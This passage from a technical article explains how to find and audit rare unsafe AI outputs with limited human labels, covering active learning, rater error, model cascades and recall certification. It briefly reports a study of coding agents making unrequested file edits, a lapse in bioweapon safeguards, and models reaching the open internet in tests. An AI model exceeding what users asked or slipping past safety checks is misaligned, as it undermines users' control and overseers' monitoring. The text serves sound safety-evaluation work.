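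Hassan and colleagues emphasise that clustering found more examples of the rarest class, emergencies. The training set had 30 with clustering, 24 with plain uncertainty sampling, 12 with random selection and none with a method that picks a representative subset of the pool. But most of these examples are GPT-3.5's variations on posts, so clustering probably found only five original emergency posts and random selection two. Emergencies also made up about 3% of the test posts, making them more common than most unsafe outputs.

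An earlier method, *D-CALM* (Hassan and Alikhani, 2023), divides each batch of labels among clusters in proportion to the classifier's error rate in each cluster. If the error rates in three clusters are 5%, 10% and 35%, a batch of 50 labels splits into 5, 10 and 35. With a neural network as the classifier, *D-CALM* beat plain uncertainty sampling in 32 of 40 comparisons on eight text datasets, and an equal split between clusters in 28.

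However, someone has to measure the error rates. Hassan and Alikhani used separate labelled sets of 500 to 2,400 examples for this, far more than the 100 to 300 labels in the budgets they were testing. For safety, they suggest that a developer could replace the error rate with the rate of missed cases where misses matter more. That rate would be even harder to measure, because a cluster where nobody has found an unsafe output has no known misses.

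### When selection adds little

Active selection helps most when random sampling would waste nearly all the labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested it on recognising hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They first used a language model to discard comments that weren't about immigration, which reduced the pool from 277,902 to 25,974. At budgets of up to 530 labels, none of the four active learning methods they tested, including entropy and BALD, was reliably better than random sampling.

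The filter was probably responsible for most of the increase in the share of hostile comments. It shrank the pool by a factor of 10.7, so if it discarded few hostile comments, it made them about 11 times as common. OpenAI's strategy achieved an overall enrichment of 12. About 22% of the comments that several people judged for the test set were hostile, and at that rate a random 500 would contain about 110. A developer with a good, cheap filter may therefore not need a clever selection rule for training labels, as long as the filter doesn't remove the cases that matter.

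*TRACE* (2026) found a small benefit from uncertainty sampling on records of people and AI controllers working together. The classifier had to identify where a failure arose, who or what caused it, and how. It reached an F1 of 0.65 after 300 labelled records with uncertainty sampling and after 400 with random sampling. Both methods then levelled off near 0.66. Saving 100 labels is worthwhile if an expert needs half an hour for each record, but the gain is much smaller than the enrichment OpenAI achieved on rare categories.

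### Correcting scores after enriched sampling

Training on an enriched sample can make a classifier overestimate how likely an output is to be unsafe. If 40% of the training labels are unsafe, the classifier tends to give an output with no informative features about a 40% chance of being unsafe, when the right figure in the pool might be 1% or 0.02%.

When enrichment has changed only the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, a simple correction exists. It uses odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*):

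corrected odds = classifier's odds × (odds of unsafe in the pool / odds of unsafe in the training labels)

This follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that an output is unsafe, given its text, equal the odds before anyone reads it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text. The training sample distorts those initial odds, and the correction replaces them.

OpenAI's shares give a worked example:

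1. In the chosen sample, 40.5% of texts were undesired, so the training odds are 0.405 / 0.595, or 0.68.
2. In the random sample, 3.4% were undesired, so the pool odds are 0.034 / 0.966, or about 0.035.
3. The correction factor is 0.035 / 0.68, or about 1/19.
4. A score of 95% has odds of 19. After correction the odds are about 1, so the real probability is about 50%.

The table shows what other scores would mean for a classifier trained on labels that are about 40% unsafe.

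| Classifier's score | If 3.4% of the pool is unsafe | If 1% is unsafe | If 0.02% is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 32% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 50% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 84% | 60% | 3% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the outputs, so it doesn't affect relevance feedback, but it does affect active search and a rule that blocks everything above 90%. It also changes which outputs uncertainty sampling selects, because with OpenAI's shares, the outputs that the classifier scores at 95% have a true probability of 50%.

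Weighting the training examples can cause the same problem. Pfister and colleagues weighted their classifiers' training examples so that those of each attack technique counted as much in total as all the other prompts. This helps a classifier learn a rare technique, but it probably also makes the technique look more common than it is.

The correction can also do harm, because active learning changes more than the proportions. It selects safe outputs that look unsafe, and these are not typical of safe outputs. Suppose a pool of 100,000 outputs contains 100 scams and 900 warnings about scams, and the classifier can't distinguish between them. Raters label a random 500 of these 1,000 and find 50 scams, and they also label 50 ordinary outputs. The classifier correctly gives anything that looks like a scam a score of 10%. But 9% of the training labels are unsafe, compared with 0.1% of the pool,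 so the formula would cut the score to about 0.1%.

A single correction factor also can't fix errors that come from particular phrases. An early version of OpenAI's classifier could label the words "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained them were hateful. Markov and colleagues dealt with such errors by adding training examples. For instance, they put both demographic groups and random objects into sentences like "[subject] is selfish", so that the classifier would learn that neither the group nor the insult is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

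A safer approach is to check the scores against new labels. The developer divides the pool into bands by score, has raters label 100 random outputs from each band, and uses the share that are unsafe as the probability for that band. If 12 of the 100 outputs that scored above 90% are unsafe, an output in that band has about a 12% chance of being unsafe, give or take 6 points. This works however the developer chose the training data, and it takes only a few hundred labels because the high bands contain most of the unsafe outputs that the classifier can recognise. It doesn't work for the lowest band, where raters would almost certainly find all 100 outputs safe whether the true rate was one in 10,000 or one in a million.

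## Rater errors and first-pass review by language models

Raters make mistakes, but most of the selection rules discussed so far treat their answers as correct. The choice of rule affects how many mistakes raters make and how far the effects of each mistake spread.

### How a wrong label spreads

Suppose a rater labels a harmless warning about scams "unsafe". Under relevance feedback, the next ranker scores similar warnings higher, so raters have to read some of them. The scores usually fall again once raters have labelled a few of these safe. If the ranker retrains after every label, the mistake wastes a handful of labels, but with batches of 100 it could waste most of a batch. The effect lasts much longer if the rater has misunderstood the policy and labels every such warning unsafe.

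Relevance feedback tends to expose false positives, but it tends to hide missed unsafe outputs, which makes them the worse error. If a rater reads the letter from the pretend grandson and labels it safe, the ranker lowers the scores of similar letters. Raters then don't see those letters, so no later label contradicts the mistake.

False positives still matter when unsafe outputs are rare. In the earlier million-output example, the ranker sent raters 2,000 outputs, of which 20 were unsafe. Raters who miss 30% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones would flag 14 of the 20 unsafe outputs and about 20 safe ones, so almost 60% of their "unsafe" labels would be wrong.

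Uncertainty sampling has a different problem, which is that it sends raters the cases they find hardest. If an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and raters get it wrong with probability *e*, one label provides this many bits of information:

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

When an output has a 50% chance of being unsafe, one rating provides 0.86 bits of information about whether it is unsafe if raters judge such outputs wrongly 2% of the time, but only 0.12 bits if they do so 30% of the time. For an output with a 10% chance of being unsafe and a 2% error rate, a rating provides 0.38 bits. A rule that allowed for rater error would therefore choose the 10% output over a 50% output with a 30% error rate. To use such a rule, the developer would need some outputs labelled by two raters, from which to predict where raters disagree.

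### Recall with imperfect reviewers

The most useful study of how rater errors affect a full review, Cormack and Grossman's *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017), separates two measures. *System recall* counts a relevant document as found once the system shows it to a reviewer. *End-to-end recall* counts it only if the reviewer also marks it relevant.

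Cormack and Grossman's first experiment used 567,528 documents and 49 topics from an early TREC collection. Three people had independently judged documents for each topic. One person's judgements served as the answer key, another's simulated the reviewer, and the third's supplied second opinions. They then swapped the last two roles, which gave 98 runs in total.

The system was the TREC baseline with a stopping rule that detects the "knee" where the gain curve flattens and ends the review well past it. Cormack and Grossman counted the system as having classified every document before the knee as relevant and every document after it as irrelevant. A second reviewer settled only the cases where the first reviewer disagreed with the system.

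| Documents counted as found | Recall | Precision | Documents reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those a person would mark relevant after reading the whole collection | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| Everything the system showed the reviewer | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| Those the reviewer marked relevant | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| Those left after second opinions | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

The system showed reviewers 94% of the relevant documents, but end-to-end recall was only 55% because reviewers recognised a little under 60% of the relevant documents they saw. At that rate, showing them every relevant document would have raised end-to-end recall only to about 59%. About 750 second opinions raised it from 55% to 64%. Cormack and Grossman conclude that spare effort is better spent on documents the reviewer may have misjudged than on searching further down the ranking.

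Reviewers' mistakes hardly affected the ranking itself. On one topic, one reviewer would have found 34% of the relevant documents by reading everything and the other would have found 59%, yet the system's recall was about the same whichever of them trained it. That is encouraging for CAL, though a ranker with only three or four unsafe examples has fewer correct labels to outweigh a wrong one. The 57% also partly reflects honest disagreement about relevance, since the answer key is only another person's judgment.

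The second experiment used one expert's opinion throughout. Roger Christman, an archivist for the state of Virginia, had reviewed 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration to decide whether each was subject to a legal hold over the Virginia Tech shooting, whether it was an archival record, and whether access to it should be restricted. At least two years later, he reviewed a sample of 2,798 again without seeing his earlier answers. Two months after that, he reviewed the 901 on which his two answers differed.

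Christman often categorized the same email differently in his first two reviews. Of the emails he placed in a category at least once, he placed 81% there both times for the legal hold, 60% for archival records and 64% for restricted records. Measured against his final answers, his original review averaged 95% recall and 83% precision. A simulated review with CAL and second opinions averaged 93% recall and 88% precision, and the difference in recall could be due to chance. For the legal hold, the simulated review needed about 40,500 labels instead of 402,000. For archival records, which made up 38% of the emails he sorted in that step, it needed 332,000 instead of 382,000.

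Rater error can also make a good search appear to have low recall. In TREC's 2009 Legal Track, the estimated recall of the best entries on four topics rose from under 20% to about 80% after an expert rechecked disputed judgements. For example, suppose a collection has 1,000 relevant documents and 700,000 irrelevant ones, and a search finds 800 of the relevant ones. If assessors recognise 70% of relevant documents and wrongly mark 0.5% of irrelevant ones as relevant, they would count about 4,200 relevant documents, 3,500 of them by mistake, and credit the search with 560. Its recall would appear to be 13% instead of 80%.

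### Rare targets and shifting standards

Rater error also depends on how often unsafe outputs turn up. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They gave up looking sooner when tools were rare.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, found a shift in the other direction. They asked people whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call purplish dots blue. Judgments of threatening faces and unethical research proposals shifted in the same way. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

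The two results may apply to different kinds of output. Wolfe and colleagues' participants searched for a tool hidden in clutter, which seems close to finding a single bad step in a long agent transcript. Deciding whether an ambiguous sales email counts as fraud seems closer to the task in Levari and colleagues' study, where participants judged items such as purplish dots one at a time with no clear dividing line.

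An enriched queue should reduce misses, because raters see unsafe outputs far more often than they would in a random sample. But under CAL, unsafe outputs become rarer in the queue as the search proceeds. Late in the review, raters may miss more of the bad steps in transcripts, which makes the search look finished when it isn't. They may also start to flag borderline replies of a kind they passed in the first batches, which keeps the search going and gives the ranker inconsistent labels.

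There is some evidence that assessors' standards shift in document review. Cormack and Grossman cite research in which assessors who saw a higher proportion of relevant documents were less likely to judge documents relevant. That fits the experiment with the dots, though Cormack and Grossman note that assessors might instead become more discriminating with experience. As of 2017, nobody had studied how a constantly updated ranking affects the people who label from it.

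Mixing known unsafe outputs into the queue can help raters miss fewer new ones. Suppose raters review 100 new outputs, one of which is unsafe. Adding ten known unsafe outputs raises the unsafe share from 1% to 10%. If Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates carried over to text, the chance that raters catch the new unsafe output would rise from 70% to 84%, which is 0.14 more unsafe outputs found on average. Reviewing ten more new outputs instead would add only about 0.07. The developer can also use the known outputs to estimate how many unsafe outputs raters are missing.

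### When to buy a second label

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a second opinion on one output and a first opinion on another. For finding unsafe outputs, there is a simple test. Let *p* be the chance that an output is unsafe before anyone labels it, *m* the share of unsafe outputs that raters miss, and *f* the share of safe outputs that they wrongly flag. If a rater labels the output safe, the chance that it is unsafe after all is

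*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

If raters are equally good and their errors are independent, a second label is more likely to find an unsafe output than a first label on the next unread output whenever this figure exceeds the chance that the unread output is unsafe. The table uses *m* = 30% and *f* = 1%.

| Chance of being unsafe before labelling | Chance after one "safe" label |
|---|---|
| 90% | 73% |
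| 60% | 31% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.3% |

So if the ranker gave an output a 60% chance and a rater called it safe, a second rater should read it before anyone reads an unseen output with a chance below 31%. Late in a search, when the best unread outputs score 1% or 2%, rereading outputs that the ranker scored high but a rater called safe is clearly better. Cormack and Grossman sent similar disagreements for a second opinion.

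Errors are rarely independent, since raters often misjudge the same outputs. If the second rater also misses 60% of the unsafe outputs that the first one missed, the 31% threshold falls to about 18%. The test also needs calibrated probabilities, which many safety classifiers don't provide.

Giving every output a second label is usually a bad use of a fixed budget. If two raters label everything and a third settles their disagreements, each output needs an average of 2 + *d* labels, where *d* is the share of outputs on which the first two disagree. With *d* at 2%, a budget of 2,000 labels covers 990 outputs. If 1% of those are unsafe and each rater misses 30% of the unsafe ones, the majority vote finds fewer than 8 unsafe outputs, compared with 14 when one rater reads all 2,000. The gap would be smaller if the ranker had put its best candidates in the first half.

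A second label on a flagged output helps confirm that the output is unsafe. When an output has a 1% chance of being unsafe, an "unsafe" label from such a rater is correct only 41% of the time. A second, independent "unsafe" label raises that to 98%, which easily justifies the extra label if the next step is to close someone's account. For training, it is usually better to label a new output, since that adds a new text as well as another judgement. The exception is a rare example that will strongly influence the next ranker, where a second label is worthwhile.

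It isn't settled whether the second rater should see the first label. Hiding it reduces bias, but showing it, ideally with the reasons for it, may help the second rater think the case through.

### The recall of a cascade

Developers increasingly have language models read outputs before people do. In a *cascade*, each stage passes only some outputs to the next. A cheap model might score the whole pool, a stronger model might recheck the outputs it flags, and people might read a few hundred of those the stronger model passes on.

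A cascade makes it practical to search for rare cases. If the first model flags 1% of the 999,800 safe outputs in the million-output pool and the second keeps 5% of those, about 500 safe outputs remain, which is few enough for raters to read. But each stage also loses unsafe outputs, and no later stage can recover them. The table tracks the pool's 200 unsafe outputs through an invented cascade.

| Stage | Share of the remaining unsafe outputs it keeps | Unsafe outputs left |
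|---|---|---|
| Cheap screening model | 90% | 180 |
| Stronger model | 80% | 144 |
| Choice of outputs that fit the reading budget | 75% | 108 |
| Human rater | 70% | 76 |

The cascade's recall is the product of the four shares, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 38%, even though no single share is below 70%. Improving the screening model from 90% to 99% would raise the total to 42%, while improving the raters from 70% to 84% would raise it to 45%.

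Multiplying the stages' recalls gives the exact overall recall only if the developer measures each stage on the outputs that reach it. Suppose half of the unsafe outputs are blatant and half are subtle, and each of two models catches 95% of the blatant ones and 45% of the subtle ones. Each model has a recall of 70% on the full set, which suggests 49% for the pair. If their errors are independent within each type, the pair catches 55%, because most of the unsafe outputs that reach the second model are blatant. The second model's recall on the outputs it receives is 79%, but this does not show that it is good at spotting subtle cases, since it still misses more than half of them.

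### Language models against active learning in a legal review

A recent dispute over legal software concerns where human review belongs in the cascade. In June 2026, Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave reported that a language-model tool from Relativity found 88% of the relevant documents in a test, while Relativity's older active learning tool found 64%. In October, Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data, a set of opioid industry documents on which they also tested S-CAL. They have a stake in the outcome because they developed CAL and S-CAL, the methods their analysis favours.

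Their main objection is that the 64% included a human stage and the 88% did not. With the active learning tool, a document counted as found only if a team of junior lawyers also marked it relevant. With the language-model tool, its own decision was final. Comparing the tools on the same task reverses the result:

| Who makes the final decision | Active learning tool | Language-model tool |
|---|---|---|
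| The software | 97.2% | 88% |
| The junior lawyers | 64% | 59.5% |

The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Multiplying 97.2% by the remaining 66% gives 64%, so nearly all of the active learning tool's apparent failure came from the lawyers who reviewed the documents after it. With those lawyers making the final decision, even software that found every relevant document would have reached only about 66%.

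The active learning tool's lead is weaker evidence. The expert found only 73 relevant documents in a random sample of 1,000, so the gap between 97.2% and 88% is about seven documents, and the gap between 64% and 59.5% is about three. Cormack and Grossman say the remaining differences have little practical significance.

Reaching 97.2% also took more than 34,000 labels. Cormack and Grossman describe S-CAL's result with a fixed budget of 2,000 labels as similar, and find that S-CAL can exceed 90% recall. However, at its stricter setting, the language-model tool agreed with the expert more closely than S-CAL did (42% overlap against 36%).

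S-CAL's practical advantage is that the user can choose how much precision to trade for recall, whereas the language-model tool offered only two usable settings. The comparison covers only one famous legal case, so the language model may have had more background knowledge than usual. Relevant documents were also hundreds of times as common in that case as unsafe outputs are in the million-output pool.

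### Using a language model to order the review

A developer can combine the two approaches. *Combining Large Language Model Classifications and Active Learning for Improved Technology-Assisted Review* describes a 2024 test by Bron, Greijn and colleagues on 4,836 paper abstracts collected for a review of post-traumatic stress, of which 183 were relevant. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 about each of four criteria separately, with yes, no or unknown as the possible answers. The model excluded an abstract if it answered no on any criterion.

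Used as a filter, the model kept 1,295 abstracts and lost 16 of the 183 relevant ones. The combined method begins with what the model kept, but doesn't end there:

1. Run Auto TAR on only the abstracts that the model kept, until it proposes 25 irrelevant ones in a row.
2. Open the search to the whole pool, including the abstracts that the model excluded.
3. Train extra classifiers on the model's written reasoning to predict when its answers agree with the human reviewer's.
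4. In each round, take ten abstracts from the usual ranking and ten from a ranking based on the model's answers and their predicted reliability. Skip those that the model excluded for a reason that looks reliable.

| Method | Recall after 1,295 abstracts | Abstracts read to reach 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as a filter | 91.3% | not reached |
| Auto TAR | 96.5% | about 1,140 |
| Combined | 96.7% | about 700 |

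Auto TAR already had higher recall than the filter for the same amount of reading. With the language model's answers added, it reached about the same final recall with almost 40% fewer labels. These results come from one small dataset and a very old model, and current models should make fewer mistakes. But it probably remains true that a language model that only changes the order of review can make mistakes without permanently excluding an unsafe output, provided the budget lasts until raters reach it.

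A cascade can also send only the uncertain cases to its slower stage. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to preference labels. A fast reward model compares two responses, and if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a slower language model that reasons before answering compares them instead. On a set of comparisons designed to be hard, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9%.

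Xu and colleagues measure uncertainty by how far a pair lies from the training data, using much the same quantity that D-optimal design uses to pick pairs. They ignore uncertainty that arises because people are evenly split, since a stronger judge can't resolve it. With the same number of calls to the judge, sending it the uncertain pairs gave more accurate preferences than sending it random ones. A developer could use the same rule to decide which pairs people review, but it would miss pairs on which the reward model is confidently wrong.

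### Anthropic's search of contractor conversations

Anthropic ran a cascade on a very large pool in 2026, after discovering that one of its safeguards had been off for eleven months. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts from the company's August Risk Report, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had used those platforms, in about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking had also switched off the logging of flagged traffic, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts:

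1. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
2. Anthropic set aside 757 that came from its own teams, which left 440.
3. It identified 378 of those as deliberate red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers in order to test a model. That left 62.
4. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

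They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This was a sensible way to search 133 million exchanges, and reading all 62 remaining transcripts made ranking them unnecessary. But the search's overall recall depends first on how many harmful conversations Claude Sonnet 5 flagged, and The Next Web doesn't report that number. Because the model screened what people wrote, it might also have missed a conversation in which innocent-looking questions drew out a dangerous answer.

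Sorting the transcripts by origin is an imperfect safeguard because real misuse could have come from someone hired as a red-teamer. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person. A red-teaming role would have given that person access and an excuse for making the requests that the search was meant to find. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been genuine misuse, there was a 66% chance that the random sample of 30 included none of them. If half of the misuse that Claude flagged had been in that group and the rest among the 62, staff would have read only about 54% of it.

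Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, thezvi (2026) says this is the right thing to worry about. Anthropic also ran a larger search that year, scanning about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

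## Estimating how many unsafe outputs were missed

If raters have found 20 unsafe outputs, the pool held at least 20. It may have held thousands more, and the developer can't rule that out using only the outputs that the ranker chose. To estimate how many the search missed, the developer has to label some outputs picked at random.

### Why the ranker's selections are not enough

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this with a short argument. In the million-output example, raters read the 2,000 outputs that the ranker chose and found 20 unsafe ones. If all 998,000 unread outputs were unsafe, raters would still have read the same 2,000 and given the same labels. A method that uses only those labels must give the same answer whether or not the unread outputs are unsafe, so a bound that holds in both cases has to allow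 for 998,000 missed outputs.

Anyone would dismiss the second pool because they trust the ranker's scores, but the estimate is supposed to test those scores. A falling rate of finds doesn't rule out the second pool either, because the rate falls once the ranker runs out of unsafe outputs it can detect, even if others remain, such as the letter from the pretend grandson.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

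Random selection solves the problem, and the chances don't have to be equal. They only have to be known and above zero. Let *π*ᵢ be the probability that output *i* enters the sample, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which dates from 1952, puts the number of unsafe outputs in the pool at

*Û* = Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ, summed over the sampled outputs

An output with a 1 in 40 chance of selection appears in one sample out of 40 on average and counts as 40 when it does, so its average count is one. Dividing *Û* by the pool size gives an estimate of prevalence, and dividing the number of unsafe outputs found by *Û* gives an estimate of recall. S-CAL's running estimate works the same way.

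Suppose the developer sorts the million outputs into three bands by score and spends 2,000 labels as follows:

| Band | Outputs | Labels | Weight of each find | Unsafe outputs found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 500 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Low | 979,000 | 500 | 1,958 | 0 | 0 |

Without weights, the estimated prevalence would be 17 unsafe outputs in 2,000 labels, or 0.85%. The weighted estimate is 95 in a million, or about 0.01%, which is much closer to the true 0.02%.

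The estimate is least reliable in the low band. If that band really contains 100 unsafe outputs, a sample of 500 has about a 5.1% chance of including one, and finding one would add 1,958 to the estimated total. The estimator is right on average, because 5.1% of 1,958 is about 100, but a single audit will usually be about 100 too low and occasionally about 1,850 too high.

Developers also use this weighting to check automated judges. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested coding agents for overeagerness, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for. They had a language model continue real coding sessions in the user's place, then ran automated judges over the results. One judge checked whether agents edited files when the user had only asked questions.

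A person then checked 30 of the 1,200 audits without seeing the verdicts. For each of three judges, the sample included four cases the judge had flagged, three it had not, and three borderline cases. Borderline cases were far more common in the sample than in the full set, so Lim and Neo weighted each group by its share of the full set. Two of the judges agreed with the person on every case the person could decide. The judge for unrequested edits had a weighted precision of 0.55 and a recall of 1.00.

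Lim and Neo blame the low precision on the person, who had let edits to comments and documentation pass although the written rule counted them. The perfect recall is uncertain because that judge left about 250 of its 300 audits unflagged, and the sample included only three clear cases from that group. Weighting removes the bias from a lopsided sample, but not the uncertainty that comes from so few cases. If the judge had wrongly passed one in ten of the 250, its true recall would be nearer 50%, yet three random checks would still have a 73% chance of finding no mistake.

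### What a clean audit rules out

Suppose the developer pays for 2,000 more labels, draws them at random from the 998,000 unread outputs, and raters find all of them safe. If a share *p* of the unread outputs is unsafe, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^2000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.15%

If a random sample of *n* unread outputs contains no unsafe ones, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate is approximately 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). For a sample of 2,000, that limit is 0.15%, or about 1,500 of the unread outputs here. The search found 20 unsafe outputs, so its recall could be anywhere from 1.3% (20/1,520) to 100%. In this example, 180 unsafe outputs actually remain, and a random sample of 2,000 has a 70% chance of missing them all.

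Mistakes by raters loosen the bound further. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if raters recognise at least a share *s* of unsafe outputs, the developer can divide the bound by *s*. If that share is 70%, the bound rises from 1,500 to about 2,100.

Dividing the audit among score bands doesn't tighten this kind of guarantee. If raters label 1,000 outputs in a middle band and 1,000 in a low band and find nothing unsafe, each band needs its own bound at a stricter confidence level, and the two bounds add up to about 3,700 missed outputs. Bands improve the estimate when unsafe outputs are concentrated in the middle band, but the guarantee must also hold when they aren't.

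The same method works much better when the items sought are common. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, a filter passes 30,000 of 100,000 sentences on for review. An auditor labels 300 random sentences from the 70,000 excluded and finds none relevant, so the filter missed at most 853. (One relevant sentence would have raised the bound to 1,287, and two to 1,668.) The auditor also labels 500 of the sentences that passed and finds 100 relevant, which implies that at least 4,983 of the 30,000 are relevant. From the two samples, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that recall is at least 85.3%. If the filter had found only 20 relevant sentences, the same bound of 853 would show only that recall was above 2%.

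A cleverer audit can't save many labels. To show that fewer than 50 unsafe outputs remain among the 998,000, a plain random audit needs about 58,000 labels, all of them safe. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid method needs a number of labels at least proportional to the size of the unread pool divided by the number of misses it must rule out, even if it uses the labels so far to choose each new output. Here the minimum is about 18,000 labels on average, for a method that passes a search that missed 50 or more unsafe outputs at most 5% of the time and passes a search that missed none at least 95% of the time. The proof covers methods that work whatever the unread outputs are like. A developer who assumes something about the ranker's scores can use fewer labels, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

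### Certifying a recall target

Lawyers usually want to show that recall has reached a target, such as 80%. The standard approach is to draw a random sample from the whole collection before the search begins, have separate reviewers label it, and hide those labels from the ranker. The share of the sample's relevant documents that the search finds is then an estimate of its recall.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) calculates how many such documents a test needs. If true recall is below 80%, the chance that the search has found all 14 of 14 randomly drawn relevant documents is less than 0.8^14, or 4.4%. With 13 documents the limit is 5.5%, which is too high for 95% confidence. The test therefore needs at least 14 documents, and with exactly 14 the search must have found them all. Larger samples allow a few misses.

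The last two columns of this table apply their figures to unsafe outputs and show the average number of random labels needed to collect the test set.

| Unsafe outputs in the test set | Number the search must find | Random labels at 2% prevalence | Random labels at 0.02% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 700 | 70,000 |
| 22 | 21 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 7,900 | 790,000 |

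Certification fits within the 2,000-label budget at a prevalence of 2%, but at 0.02% even the smallest test set takes 35 times that many labels. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points requires even more labels. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, put the requirement at about 385 relevant documents, or 38,500 random labels at a prevalence of 1%. At 0.02%, the million-output pool contains only 200 unsafe outputs, fewer than the 385 needed.

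In legal review, using the smallest test set often increases the total work. A search that has to continue until it finds all 14 documents in a test set will reach about 93% recall on average, well past the 80% target, and the last documents take the most work to find. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews for nine categories of Reuters news stories. In one category of moderate difficulty, the worst of 100 runs took 14 times as much work with a test set of 14 as with one of 30. But for stories about Algeria, which made up 0.24% of the collection, the smallest test set required the least work, because reviewers had to read about 410 irrelevant stories for each relevant one they added to it. Unsafe outputs, at 0.02%, are about ten times rarer than the Algeria stories.

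### Why repeated checks spoil the test

Lewis and colleagues show that checking the test set after every batch, and stopping as soon as the search has found 80% of it, ends the search too early. The rule stops the search the first time estimated recall reaches the goal, which is often when the estimate is too high by chance. For example, if the goal is 50% recall and the test set holds ten documents, the search stops on finding the fifth of them, when its average recall is 5/11, or 45%. With a goal of 80% and a test set of 50, it would stop at the fortieth find and fall short of the goal more than half the time.

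A common variant is worse because it repeats the test until it passes. The team searches until it stops finding relevant outputs, labels a random sample of the rest, and stops if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise it adds the sample to the training data and repeats the process. If each sample has a 5% chance of containing nothing relevant when too much remains, the team has about a 40% chance of stopping too early within ten independent attempts.

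Lewis and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance. With a test set of 50 items, the search ends when it has found 45 of them, no matter how often anyone checks the results. The 95% guarantee then applies to that single stopping point.

A developer who wants several separate audits can allow for them by making each one stricter. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's figures, showing that less than 1% of an unread pool is relevant takes 299 labeled items, with none found relevant. If the plan allows ten such checks, each needs 528 labels, or 5,280 in total when every check uses a fresh sample. Fresh samples matter because a ranker trained on an audit's labels may have fixed only the mistakes that the audit exposed, so those labels can no longer be used to certify it.

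### Stopping rules without a random sample

Random samples require so much labeling that many reviews instead stop based on evidence the search already produces. The simplest rules stop a review after a fixed number of rounds, or when recent batches contain few relevant documents. A rule based on recent batches makes economic sense, since it stops the review when finding another relevant document would take too much work, but it has no particular connection with recall.

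Cormack and Grossman's *knee method* uses the slope of the gain curve. It finds the point where the curve bends most sharply and calculates

(finds before the bend / documents read before it) ÷ ((finds after the bend + 1) / documents read after it)

The review stops once reviewers have read at least 1,000 documents and this ratio has reached 156 minus the number of finds, or 6 if there have been at least 150 finds. The target is 70% recall.

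Suppose raters find 20 unsafe outputs in their first 500 labels and none in the next 1,500. The ratio is 0.04 ÷ (1/1,500), or 60. With 20 finds the threshold is 136, so the search would have to continue to 3,900 labels. Grossman and Cormack's other rule of thumb is to stop once irrelevant documents outnumber relevant ones by more than 1,000, which would have ended this search after 1,041 labels. Their third rule, the *budget method*, also requires reviewers to have read ten times the size of the pool, divided by the number of finds, which here is 500,000 outputs.

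All slope rules assume that once finds become rare, they stay rare. That is reasonable when relevant documents resemble one another. But if a pool contains several unrelated kinds of harm, raters could find very few unsafe outputs for a long time after the phishing emails run out, then find many more if the ranker happened on another kind.

*Model-based* rules use the ranker's probabilities to estimate what is left. Yang and colleagues estimate recall as

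sum of the probabilities of the outputs already read / sum of the probabilities of all outputs

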